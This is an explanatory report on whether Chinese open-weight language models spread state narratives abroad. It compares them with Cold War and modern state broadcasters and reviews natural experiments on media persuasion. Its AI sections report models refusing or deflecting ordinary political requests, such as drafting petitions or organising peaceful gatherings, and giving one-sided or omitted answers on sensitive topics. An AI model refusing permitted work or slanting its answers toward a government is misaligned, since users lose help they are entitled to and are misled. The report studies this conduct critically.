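# Do open-weight AI models spread state narratives across borders?

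## What does it mean to say that a model carries a state's narrative?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the files that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can download, change and run it. Many of the most used open-weight language models (programs that answer questions and write text) come from Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the start-up DeepSeek. Chinese law requires AI services for the public in China to uphold "socialist core values", and because the same companies release their models worldwide, there is a worry that the models spread the Chinese government's positions to other countries.

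In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) studied Japanese models that firms had built on Chinese ones and raised the possibility of "ideological export". NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in its comparison. CBS News (2026), in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, flatly described Qwen as "embedded with China-friendly narratives".

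Some people hope for the same effect in the other direction. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares open models with Hollywood films as a source of soft power, or influence through attraction. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for "leading open models founded on American values", and RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a tool of soft power for both countries. The general claim is that a model trained under one government's rules and used worldwide may spread that government's positions. Governments have tried to do this before through radio and television.

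A state narrative is an account of events or institutions that a government promotes as its official position, and it can be true. A model's answer may match Beijing's claim that China has built a great deal of solar power simply because the claim is true, so a match alone is weak evidence of slant. A better test changes only the country, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did with requests for political help in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They also warn against reading too much into a gap between Chinese and American models, since the two groups differ in training data and design as well as in the laws that apply to their makers.

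A model can carry a state's narrative whether or not anyone planned to export it, and users abroad get the same answer either way. Liu and colleagues argue that a domestic restriction can affect foreign users without the state reaching them directly. Colville, Yang and colleagues see more intent behind the spread. Their study *Guided Intelligence*, which received funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, cites Chinese officials and scholars who want generative AI to serve "external propaganda".

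### How developers make a model, and how people reach it

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of the model's many small computing units affects the others. What the model tends to say about Taiwan depends on billions of weights at once, so researchers can't find a line in the file that reads "Taiwan is part of China". They have to ask the model instead. In a test called an audit, they put a fixed set of questions to the model and score its replies.

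The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training that set a model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses. Politics can enter at either stage. The pretraining documents may include state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, also examines a route that bypasses training. A chatbot that looks up news while it answers can pick up a state outlet's version of events, whatever its weights contain.

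Other people then change the published model, by fine-tuning or other means, and the result is called a derivative model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its developer. For example, a Tokyo start-up might fine-tune Qwen on Japanese text. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, some built on Qwen and some on Llama, from the American company Meta. A Llama model trained to imitate R1 is hard to classify as either American or Chinese.

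A system prompt is a smaller intervention than any of this. It is a set of instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message, and it does not change the weights. Ito and Takaguchi used one to tell every model in their test to answer in Chinese.

There are four access paths, or ways to reach a model:

- the developer's own app;
- the developer's paid interface, through which other companies' software sends requests;
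- the servers of another company that hosts the model;
- a local copy on the user's own machines.

The last is open to fewer people than it sounds, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

How a user reaches a model matters because a product contains more than weights. In the Safety Report's example, ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Liu and colleagues conclude that a restriction in the provider's own service applies only there, while one trained into the weights is present in every copy. The software around the weights can also hide a model's slant. Colville and colleagues found that DeepSeek's hosted chatbot often declined sensitive questions, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, answered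 them in full on the company's own site. When they ran the two models locally or through another host, both gave answers closer to the official Chinese line.

### Statements, silences and values

People who say a model carries a state's narrative may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is quite different.

In the plainest sense, a model carries a state's narrative when it makes false or one-sided statements. Colville and colleagues call the crude form "hard propaganda", a short, firm reply in the language of a foreign ministry, such as one from DeepSeek declaring Taiwan Chinese territory "since ancient times". Milder cases read like any other chatbot answer. Asked about China's international reputation, several Qwen models gave overwhelmingly positive lists, and one put the criticisms under a single heading, between sentences giving China's response to them. Every item on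 such a list could be accurate. A reply that answers the question, but in a government's terms or from its point of view, is called state-aligned framing.

A model can also withhold information, either by refusing to answer or by leaving facts out. Users notice a refusal, but an omission is harder to notice. When Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and described the government's "swift" response. Liu and colleagues found that models shifted from refusing toward deflecting when the conversation was in Chinese, so counting refusals can miss some of the withheld information. Colville and colleagues also report that guided answers remained in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek, whose developers believed that removing refusals had removed the party's influence.

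The broadest charge is that a model carries a state's general values, such as putting order before dissent or economic development before free speech, and it is also the hardest to trace to a particular source. NurAI is a chatbot for Muslims in Southeast Asia, built on a Chinese model. When a gay user asked it about protecting their rights, it said these included education, employment, healthcare and safety, but did not mention expression or protest. Colville and colleagues see a state-centred idea of rights in this reply. But the reply also appealed to Islamic teaching, and NurAI's Malaysian makers may have wanted it to answer that way.

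Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models they tested refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The models were also much more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when an identical request concerned a foreign or invented country. A general preference for order could explain the first result, but it should apply equally to every country, so the overall pattern is closer to a rule about China's politics.

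### Five conditions for influence abroad

For a model to move opinion in another country, five things must all hold.

1. **The slant is in the model.** If it sits only in a filter on the developer's app, a download leaves it behind.
2. **It survives reuse.** Fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a deliberate clean-up may weaken it before anyone abroad sees an answer.
3. **People use the model.** Reach is the number or share of people who use a medium in a given period. Downloads are a poor stand-in for it, since one company can download a file once and serve a million customers, while an automated test system can fetch it a thousand times and serve nobody.
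4. **They meet the political content.** Exposure means actual contact with that content. A programmer who uses Qwen all day to fix code adds to its reach and may never be exposed.
5. **It changes what they think.** The comparison is with what they would have thought after consulting some other source, so a fact they never learn counts too.

Researchers measure the last of these in two ways. The persuasion rate is the share of people a message persuades to adopt the intended view or action, among those it reached who were not already convinced. In experiments, researchers often report the shift in average opinion instead, measured in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of opinions in the group studied.

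To estimate how many people a slanted model persuades, we have to multiply the estimates for each condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people use products built on the model, the slant survives in half of those products, and one user in a hundred ever asks about a subject it affects. If users are spread evenly across the products, 50,000 people encounter the slant. If it persuades 5 percent of them, and none of them were convinced beforehand, the model changes 2,500 minds. Different guesses would give a hundred times more or almost none. Even an alarming audit only helps estimate whether the slant exists and, if the audit covers derivative models, whether the slant survives in them.

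Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions on a model also affect ordinary tasks such as organising, drafting and translating, an effect this sum leaves out. If a model refuses to draft a petition, the user has to spend time writing it, or perhaps never writes it, without anyone's opinion changing.

### A broadcast and a downloadable file

A foreign radio service has to meet similar conditions: people must tune in, hear the political programmes and believe them. But radio and AI models differ in structure, and a model run on its developer's servers falls somewhere between a broadcast and a download.

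| | Broadcast | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject? | The station's editors | The user | The user |
| Does the audience know the source? | Usually, from the station's name | Usually, from the app's name | Only if the product's maker discloses it |
| Can the receiver alter the content? | No | Within limits, by instructions | Yes, down to the weights |
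| Can the sender update or withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | Only by releasing new versions |

Broadcasters can put a minister's speech between other items, and everyone listening will hear it. A chatbot's user usually has to raise a subject first, although the sensitive subjects are not always obvious. The technology site The Decoder reported that an AI assistant from the e-reader company Boox began blocking the words "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for Xi Jinping, but many people have other reasons to ask about the bear. Only the user who meets a refusal sees it, while anyone with a receiver can record a broadcast and complain about it.

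For about two decades, the CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to communist Eastern Europe. An AI model's origin can also be hidden from users, without any covert operation. Colville and colleagues note that the permissive licences on Chinese open models let a company build a product without disclosing which model it uses.

The receiver of an open-weight model can change it, whereas a radio listener cannot change the broadcast. On 31 October 2026 the company Interpretic AI released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from which it had removed the censorship, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Receivers can also add political restrictions. Colville and colleagues describe how models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

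The sender gives up control once a model is released. Hosting sites can take the model down, but the Safety Report notes that nobody can recall the copies already made and that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight risks in general spread "internationally and irreversibly". Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing future models, as Webster points out, but that would not affect the files already abroad. If a government reverses a policy in March, its radio station can announce the new position that evening, but copies of a model from January will still give the old one.

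## How many people did state broadcasters reach abroad?

Governments began running regular radio services for foreign listeners in the late 1920s. Radio Moscow went on air in 1929, the BBC's first overseas service in 1932 and Voice of America (VOA) in 1942. Politicians such as the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels saw radio as a "limitless medium", according to Browne's *International Radio Broadcasting* (1982). By 1981 some countries were spending $100 million a year or more on foreign broadcasts, and a few spent as much to keep other countries' broadcasts out.

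Radio Moscow promoted communism and Soviet foreign policy in dozens of languages, from English to Zulu. Browne, who listened to it for nearly 20 years, kept hearing that workers and peasants were important, that the Soviet economy was strong, and that the capitalist countries were growing weaker. VOA explained American life and policy and played a lot of music. The BBC broadcast in about 40 languages and reserved some airtime for British affairs.

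Radio Free Europe (launched in 1950) and Radio Liberty (1953) instead tried to stand in for the free press that their listeners lacked, so they reported on events inside Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union in local languages. Parta's *Under the Radar* describes how both stations nearly closed in the early 1970s, after the public learned that the CIA had created and funded them. They survived with a new independent status and merged in 1976 as RFE/RL.

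The best-known recent services are television channels with large social media operations. Russia launched RT in 2005 to give foreign audiences a Russian view of world events. CGTN, the global arm of China's state television, broadcasts in English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

### Counting listeners where surveys were impossible

Stations could survey their audiences, but around 1980 a sample of 1,000 people cost $25,000 to $50,000, and Browne warned that nine out of ten of them might not listen to foreign radio at all. Surveys were also easiest to run in rich democracies, where people had the least need of foreign radio. Radio Moscow did little formal research and invited letters instead. It said it received 300,000 letters and cards in 1980, but people who write to a station usually like it, and Browne noticed that the same names kept turning up on its "Moscow Mailbag" programme.

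Western stations couldn't run surveys in the Soviet Union, where the authorities would have treated them as something close to spying, so Radio Liberty questioned Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Parta (2007), who directed the research unit, SAAOR, describes the work in *SAAOR Survey Methodology*. At the Brussels World's Fair in 1958, interviewers approached more than 300 Soviet visitors and found 65 who listened to the station. From 1970, independent research firms did the interviewing. Many travellers would not sit through a formal interview, so interviewers chatted with them about the media in general and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. By 1990 the firms had completed more than 50,000 interviews.

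These travellers were not typical of the country. About a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9 percent of Soviet adults, and they were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged. *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (Parta, 2007) describes how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology corrected for this. The researchers divided the adult population into 24 groups by age, education, sex and urban or rural residence, then divided those groups by ten regions to make 240. They took each group's size from census data and its listening rate from the interviews. Where a group had few or no travellers, they used a formula to estimate its rate from the totals for broader groups. They multiplied each group's rate by its size and added up the results.

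Suppose a country's population is half urban men and half rural women. Interviewers meet 100 of the men, of whom 30 listen, and ten of the women, of whom one listens. The raw listening rate is 28 percent, but giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 20 percent. The rural estimate depends on one woman, and if the interviewer misunderstood her and she never listens, the national figure drops to 15 percent. Parta's unit judged how far it could trust each group's figure by checking how much one misclassified person would change the result.

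The travellers had passed loyalty checks before they left, and no formula could correct for this. Parta (2007) acknowledges in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that such people might not admit to listening to a station that their government considered hostile. But they were probably more interested in politics than their neighbours at home, which would push the estimate up. The unit also had an interest in finding a sizeable audience, because Radio Liberty had fended off attacks in Congress by showing that it had one. But the interviewers did not know that any particular station had a special interest in the results, and the BBC and VOA relied on the same data.

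Soviet sociologists had meanwhile done their own research. At a 2004 conference, one of them, Elena Bashkirova, presented findings from the Academy of Sciences archives on 6,365 people in six large cities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Of these, 27 percent listened to Western radio every week, and another 35 percent listened occasionally. In *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives*, Parta (2007) considers this strong support for his own estimate that about a quarter of adults listened weekly.

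The match is less exact than it looks because Parta's estimate covered the whole country. In his data, city people listened much more than villagers did, so his figure for the cities alone would probably have been well above 27 percent. Either the traveller interviews overstated the audience somewhat, or some people hid their listening from a Soviet interviewer.

Surveys inside Russia in the early 1990s provide a looser check on Parta's estimates. He concludes from them that 30 to 40 percent of adults had heard Western radio at some time during the Cold War, though a 1992 survey put some individual stations as high as 55 percent. The 30 to 40 percent range is hardly more than the third of adults he estimated for 1980 alone, which again suggests that his estimates are, if anything, on the high side. The surveys still leave little doubt that the audience was in the tens of millions.

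### From signal to listening

*Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) estimates that Western stations together reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in a typical week between 1978 and 1990. VOA reached about 15 percent for most of the 1980s, and the BBC reached between 5 and 10 percent. Radio Liberty's audience rose from 10 percent in 1988 to almost 17 percent in the second half of 1989, after the Soviet government stopped jamming it, but most of the new listeners came from other Western stations. The earliest estimates, based on about 2,000 interviews from 1970 to 1972, are the least reliable. They put VOA at 23 percent, while later samples put it between 15 and 19 percent, and Parta cannot say whether the audience shrank or the method improved.

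For Eastern Europe, Parta's later book estimates that about half of all adults listened to Western radio after the 1950s, but it doesn't say whether this means weekly or yearly listening. In the surveys Browne collected, Radio Moscow rarely reached more than 20 percent of any section of a foreign population each week, while VOA and the BBC sometimes reached two or three times that share. Rival Western broadcasters had commissioned those surveys, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit listening to Moscow.

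All these percentages depend on the period over which listeners are counted. A broadcaster can report a large audience by counting everyone its signal covers, while an advertiser would want to know how many people are listening at a given moment. The table shows the Soviet audience for Western radio in 1989 on measures ranging from signal coverage to listening at a given moment, using Parta's percentages and an adult population of 210 million.

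| Soviet adults, 1989 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the target area | 100% | 210 million |
| Listened at least once in the year | 30% | 63 million |
| Listened in an average month | 27% | 57 million |
| Listened in an average week | 25% | 52 million |
| Listened on an average day | 12% | 25 million |
| Listening at an average moment | 0.25% | 0.5 million |

The last row is based on an illustrative assumption that each person listened for half an hour on the days they tuned in. That makes 12.5 million hours of listening a day, or about half a million people listening on average at any given time. The same audience could therefore be reported as 50 million listeners or as half a million.

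Reach and frequency of listening can also move in opposite directions. In 1980, when the Soviet Union was jamming only Radio Liberty, about a third of adults heard a Western station during the year, slightly more than in 1989. But the average weekly listener tuned in 2.2 times a week in 1980 and 3.4 times in 1989, so the smaller 1989 audience heard more of the content.

### News, music and distrust

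Some regular listeners may have had no interest in politics. When Radio Liberty's interviewers asked travellers in 1985 why they listened to Western stations, 77 percent said they wanted the latest news, 70 percent wanted information they couldn't get at home, and only 20 percent mentioned entertainment (Parta 2007, *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?*). In the Soviet survey of city people, however, 69 percent mentioned music and entertainment, and 45 percent mentioned news and information.

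Parta attributes most of this gap to age. People aged 16 to 24 made up 44 percent of the audience in the Soviet survey, but few people that age could get permission to travel abroad. VOA also gave them a good reason to listen with Willis Conover's jazz hour, which began in 1955 and played music that the Soviet authorities frowned on. The quarter of adults who listened each week therefore included many who tuned in for the music, though anyone who left the radio on would have heard the news between songs.

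Listeners who wanted news often wanted it about their own country. Radio Liberty's listeners consistently ranked its newscasts and information about the Soviet Union above other programmes, and in 1975 six in ten listened to its readings of samizdat, the banned writing that people copied and passed around by hand. Four in ten of the travellers interviewed in 1985 used Western radio to check Soviet media reports.

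Demand for foreign radio depended on how bad the domestic media were. As Soviet newspapers and television became livelier under Mikhail Gorbachev, the weekly audience for all Western stations fell from 25.6 percent in 1985 to 18.9 percent in 1986, while most of them were still being jammed. The audience recovered later in the decade, when people wanted help making sense of the upheaval. In countries with a free press, foreign radio never had such weak domestic competition, and Browne noted that few people there listened to it.

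### Big budgets, uncertain audiences

RT and CGTN sought viewers in those countries as well as in poorer ones. In 2009, China reportedly allocated $6 billion to expanding its state media globally, according to *Beijing's Global Megaphone* (Cook, 2020), a report for the US democracy group Freedom House. Australian media reported in 2018 that CGTN was running a $500 million advertising campaign. That is similar to the entire annual budget of the BBC World Service, which the National Audit Office's *BBC World Service savings programmes* (2025) puts at £358 million for 2025–26.

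By December 2019 CGTN's English Facebook page had 90 million followers, more than any other media outlet on the site, and Facebook said that very few followers of Chinese state media were fake. But following a page takes only one click, and Chinese outlets recruited followers with advertisements showing pandas and high-speed trains. That month CGTN posted English-language videos about an alleged terrorist threat from the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. One video drew just over 25,000 views within hours, or about one for every 3,600 followers. Cook calls that number of views relatively high for CGTN.

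Cook concludes that Chinese state outlets still have limited reach themselves, so Beijing has become skilled at placing its material in foreign newspapers and television schedules. Cook estimates that Chinese state content reaches hundreds of millions of people abroad across television, radio and social media, and notes that it often carries no clear sign of its origin.

RT's main audience figure is 100 million viewers a week, from a 2017 survey in 47 countries by the market research firm Ipsos. RT announced the figure in a statement carried by the trade body AIB (2018), and Ipsos confirmed it to fact-checkers at Voice of America, a rival broadcaster. RT has also claimed 43 million weekly viewers in 15 European countries. The Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* looked into that claim and concluded that the channel had failed to win over Western audiences, according to JAMnews' *Nationalists,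 crown-skeptics and 'yellow vests'*.

Narrower measurements give smaller audiences. RT, citing Britain's official television ratings, claimed nearly 2.5 million British viewers over three months of 2012, or roughly one person in 25. Nieman Lab (2022) found RT's web reach in Britain, France and Germany unimpressive, based on data from the Oxford researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen. Some of RT's social media numbers were very large, but those are among the easiest to manipulate.

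### The American and British services in 2025 and 2026

While China was expanding its state media, the United States dismantled much of its own, including parts of Voice of America (VOA). The campaign site SaveVOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* starts with an executive order that President Trump signed on 14 March 2025. In October 2026 the government was still paying 420 radio staff a total of $1.6 million a week while keeping them from working, according to *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week* (Hong, 2026). In November, a federal appeals court ruled that Kari Lake, whom Trump had put in charge of the broadcasters' parent agency, had unlawfully tried to fire VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

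The BBC World Service shrank less drastically. Its funding fell by 21 percent in real terms between 2021–22 and 2025–26, and it lost about 480 posts. Its weekly audience dropped from 365 million in 2021–22 to 313 million in 2024–25. According to the National Audit Office's *BBC World Service achieved savings but sees a fall in audiences*, the BBC attributes 30 million of that loss to closing radio services in 13 languages and television services in six, and the rest to wider market changes, including lower demand for news after the pandemic.

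The audience then grew again, to 355 million a week in 2025–26. Advanced Television's *BBC grows global audience to over half a billion* (2026) reports that the BBC attributes the growth to its move to digital services and a run of major news stories, and says the World Service's digital audience rose by more than 40 percent. The government has also raised its contribution, from £104 million in 2024 to £148 million, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *BBC World Service* (2026).

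These totals aren't directly comparable with the Cold War figures. The BBC now counts weekly use of television, radio, websites and social media, and tries to count each person only once, as Mediaweek's *This is a proper news audience* explains. So someone who reads one article in a week adds as much to the 355 million as someone who listens every morning.

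## Did foreign broadcasts change what their audiences believed?

About a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio each week, but that doesn't prove the broadcasts changed anyone's mind. Suppose a survey found that regular listeners distrusted the Soviet government more than other people did. The broadcasts might have made them distrustful, or people who already distrusted the government might have looked for foreign news. Researchers call the second possibility self-selection. They can compare listeners with non-listeners of the same age, sex and education, but they rarely know what each person thought before they started listening.

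Self-selection can also hide an effect. In *Persuasion*, a review of research on advertising, campaigns and news, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) describe two early studies that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. By the end, most voters had only become surer of their original views, and those who saw the most of the campaigns were, if anything, the least likely to switch parties. For decades, most researchers held that mass communication had "minimal effects". But committed supporters tend to follow campaigns closely, so these studies couldn't show how campaigns affect less committed voters.

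### Natural experiments

Researchers can get around the problem where a hill blocks the signal. Suppose there are two neighbouring villages near a border, one on a slope facing a foreign transmitter and the other behind the hill. Only the first receives the station, for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics. Researchers can compare everyone in the first village with everyone in the second, whether or not they listen. Self-selection no longer matters, because nobody moved behind the hill to avoid the broadcasts. This is a natural experiment, in which geography or weather, rather than a researcher, divides people into groups as if at random.

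The method fails if the hill affects politics in some other way. It might also cut the village off from jobs, or have sheltered it during a war. Researchers therefore check whether the two sets of villages are similar in age, education and wartime losses. They can also test a station that should have no effect, such as one in a language the villagers don't understand. If that station seems to change votes too, the terrain is probably responsible.

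### The persuasion rate

The natural experiment gives a difference between two places. To turn it into a statement about the people who heard the message, economists use the persuasion rate:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, here the people within reach of the signal, and C is the control group, the people out of reach.

- **yT and yC** are the shares of each group who do what the message encourages, such as voting for a particular party.
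- **eT and eC** are the shares of each group who are exposed to the message. The second isn't always zero, because people without reception at home may listen in the car or at a cousin's house.
- **y0** is the share who would have acted that way without any message. Researchers usually can't observe it, so they use yC instead.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of leaflets urging people to vote. Turnout is only one percentage point higher in the treatment group than in the control group, but just 10 percent of the treatment group received a leaflet, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. In a treated town of 1,000 people, 100 get the leaflet, and 20 of those would not otherwise have voted. Turnout rises by ten people, so the leaflet persuaded half of those it could have persuaded. The formula gives the same answer: 100 × 0.01/0.10 × 1/0.20 = 50 percent.

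The same adjustment makes different studies comparable. When the conservative channel Fox News arrived in American towns, the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote rose by about half a percentage point. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the independent channel NTV raised the opposition's vote by 2.2 points in the areas that received it. After allowing for how many people watched, the persuasion rates are 11.6 percent for Fox News and 10.2 percent for NTV. DellaVigna and Gentzkow conclude that partisan news coverage typically persuades 10 to 20 percent of the people it could persuade. These figures are for domestic media and serve here as a benchmark for foreign broadcasts.

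*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual calculation does not, in general, give the true persuasion rate for any group of people. One problem is that the first part of the formula describes people who listen because they happen to get a signal, while y0 describes the whole population, including people who would never listen. If the two groups differ in politics, the result mixes the two. A persuasion rate is therefore best read as a rough estimate, and a difference between 4 and 5 percent means little.

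### Serbian radio turned Croats against Serbs

From 1991 to 1995, Croatia and Serbia were on opposite sides of a war that caused about 20,000 casualties, mostly civilian. Serbia's public radio, RTS, continued to promote Serbian nationalism in the following decade. It broadcast for Serbs in Serbia, but its signal reached some Croatian villages near the border, where people understand Serbian about as easily as Britons understand Americans.

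DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-border media and nationalism*, took a portable radio to the centre of 139 villages to test whether it could receive the Serbian broadcaster RTS, and picked it up in 16. They also asked 70 people on the streets of nine villages what they listened to. In villages where the radio had picked up RTS, 32 percent of respondents listened to Serbian radio at least once a week and 26 percent never did. In the other villages, 16 percent listened at least weekly and 62 percent never did.

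Listeners were more likely than non-listeners to enjoy Serbian music, and some of the singers they liked were no longer welcome in Croatia. Only 9 percent of the coverage on Serbian public radio concerned neighbouring countries, but much of that was about the war and war crimes. People who tuned in for the music therefore also heard the Serbian side of a war they had lived through.

Serbian radio did not win over its Croatian listeners. In Croatia's 2007 election, extreme nationalist parties won about 7 percent of the vote in the region studied, and Serbian radio added 2.6 percentage points to their share. The moderate nationalists lost votes, and there were some signs that the Social Democrats, the large party most neutral towards Serbia, gained a few. Villages where people could hear the station were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" in their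 centre.

The persuasion rate here measures the share of listeners whom the radio drove to the opposing side, the extreme nationalists. Their vote share rose by 2.26 points, which at 56.2 percent turnout is about 1.27 percent of all eligible voters. Exposure was 31.3 points higher in villages with reception, and 94.3 percent of eligible voters did not already support these parties, so the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.0127/0.313 × 1/0.943 = 4.3 percent. Using the 2.6-point increase from the main results would give about 5 percent, and a separate calculation based on signal strength gives 2.7 percent. All of these are well below the rates for Fox News and NTV, although 2.6 points is a large increase for parties that win only 7 percent of the vote.

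Hungarian radio also reaches Croatia, but few Croats understand it, and it had no effect on the vote. The results also held in a larger group of 417 villages, for which DellaVigna and colleagues calculated signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters' positions. But the main comparison rests on only 16 villages, and the radio had no visible effect there on the 2003 election, when many refugees had not yet returned and Serbia was still repairing its transmitters.

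A laboratory experiment at the university in Vukovar, a Croatian city that Serb forces had occupied, helps to explain the result. Croatian students listened to three news items and two songs. Everyone heard the same two Croatian news items, but the last item and the songs came from a Croatian station, from RTS or from B92, an independent Serbian station, depending on the group. Students who heard the RTS version expressed much more hostility towards Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio, and B92 had a smaller effect. None of the news mentioned the war, but one of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. The songs may therefore have increased hostility more than the news did.

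### Russian television moved its sympathisers

Russian television also reached Ukraine while the two countries were in conflict, and the average viewer moved towards Russia's position. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. Russia had just annexed Crimea and was backing a developing separatist conflict in eastern Ukraine. Near the Russian border, some Ukrainian towns and villages received a clear analogue television signal from Russia, while the terrain blocked it from reaching their neighbours.

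Pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better where people could watch Russian television. A channel can raise a party's vote by changing people's minds or by getting the party's existing supporters to the polls. To distinguish between the two, Peisakhin and Rozenas combined the local election results with a survey of television habits, attitudes and voting. They concluded that Russian television had persuaded people and had not simply mobilised existing supporters.

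The broadcasts had the largest effect on people who had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past. People with strong pro-Western views were either unaffected or shifted further away from Russia. The overall effect favoured Russia because this part of Ukraine had long voted for pro-Russian candidates.

The same channel could therefore help its government in one region and harm it in another. To use invented figures, if the channel added ten points to the pro-Russian vote among sympathisers and took five points off it among opponents, that vote would rise by 5.5 points in a region where 70 percent of people are sympathisers and fall by half a point where only 30 percent are. In both regions the two groups would end up further apart. The mix of sympathisers and opponents probably explains much of the contrast with Croatia, where nearly all the listeners in question belonged to the side that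 the Serbian broadcasts offended.

### The BBC in Italy and West German television in East Germany

A broadcast can also change what people do without changing what they believe. During the German occupation of Italy in the Second World War, the BBC broadcast to Italians from London. Its signal reached them by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and sunspots affected how well it travelled. In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) used monthly changes in sunspot activity as a natural experiment, because neither the partisans nor the occupiers could influence them. They found that the BBC strongly affected the intensity of the resistance.

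Guido Tabellini, one of the researchers, concludes that the BBC mainly helped partisans to coordinate by giving them timely information. According to his university, Bocconi, the effect of good reception was strongest right before a clash, and reception months earlier made no difference. If the BBC had inspired people to resist, good reception in one month should have led to more fighting several months later. Many of the partisans presumably wanted to fight the occupiers already. The study is good evidence that foreign radio can matter in a war, but little evidence that it converts listeners.

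East Germany is the more surprising case, because people there could watch uncensored television from a richer country in their own language. Most of the population received West German channels, but some areas, including much of the region around Dresden, were too far away or too low-lying. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret to compare people in areas with and without reception. They then scaled up the difference to allow for how many people watched, by the same reasoning as dividing by eT − eC.

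Watching the Western channels made people more content with their lives in the East and more favourable towards the communist government. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched them mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear. People in a dictatorship may hide their real opinions even in an anonymous survey, but that should affect the areas with and without Western television about equally, unless watching it made people more cautious.

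The finding also clashes with a popular account of the 1989 revolution, that West German news brought more East Germans onto the streets by showing them that others were protesting. If that were right, protest should have spread more readily where people could watch Western news. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) presents a study by Kern that found no such effect. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern re-examined the question in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* and found no evidence that West German television played an important part. Their result doesn't rule out a role for television, because viewers could have passed news of the protests to non-viewers by telephone or word of mouth within hours.

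### Chinese state videos in 19 countries

All these natural experiments took place near borders or in wartime. China now tries to win over people in countries thousands of miles away, and researchers have tested its material by showing it to randomly chosen viewers.

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 6,276 participants in 19 countries, about 330 per country, from Kenya and Peru to Britain and Singapore. Participants were split into four groups: one watched videos from CGTN, one watched videos from Voice of America and other US government outlets, one watched some of each, and one watched nature films. Afterwards, all participants said on a six-point scale whether they preferred the Chinese or the American model.

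Among people who watched nature films, 16 percent thought the Chinese system was superior to the American one, compared with 54 percent of those who watched the Chinese videos. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) and The Diplomat (2024) say these percentages refer to the two countries' political models, while Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* says they refer to the economic models. The abstract of the journal version, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), no longer gives the percentages, and says instead that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

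Both descriptions can be true. A six-point scale has no neutral middle, so anyone who moves from three to four crosses from the American side to the Chinese side. If 38 percent of people took that one step and nobody else moved, the share on the Chinese side would go from 16 to 54 percent, but the average answer would change by only 0.38 of a point. The average suggests that many people with no firm opinion leaned the other way, even though the percentages look like mass conversion.

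The formula converts these percentages into a persuasion rate of 100 × 0.38/1 × 1/0.84, or about 45 percent, roughly four times the rate for Fox News. The comparison is unfair because Fox News had to attract its own viewers and then change how they voted, while the participants in this experiment agreed to watch the videos and answered questions straight afterwards. Nobody knows how many of them still preferred the Chinese model a month later.

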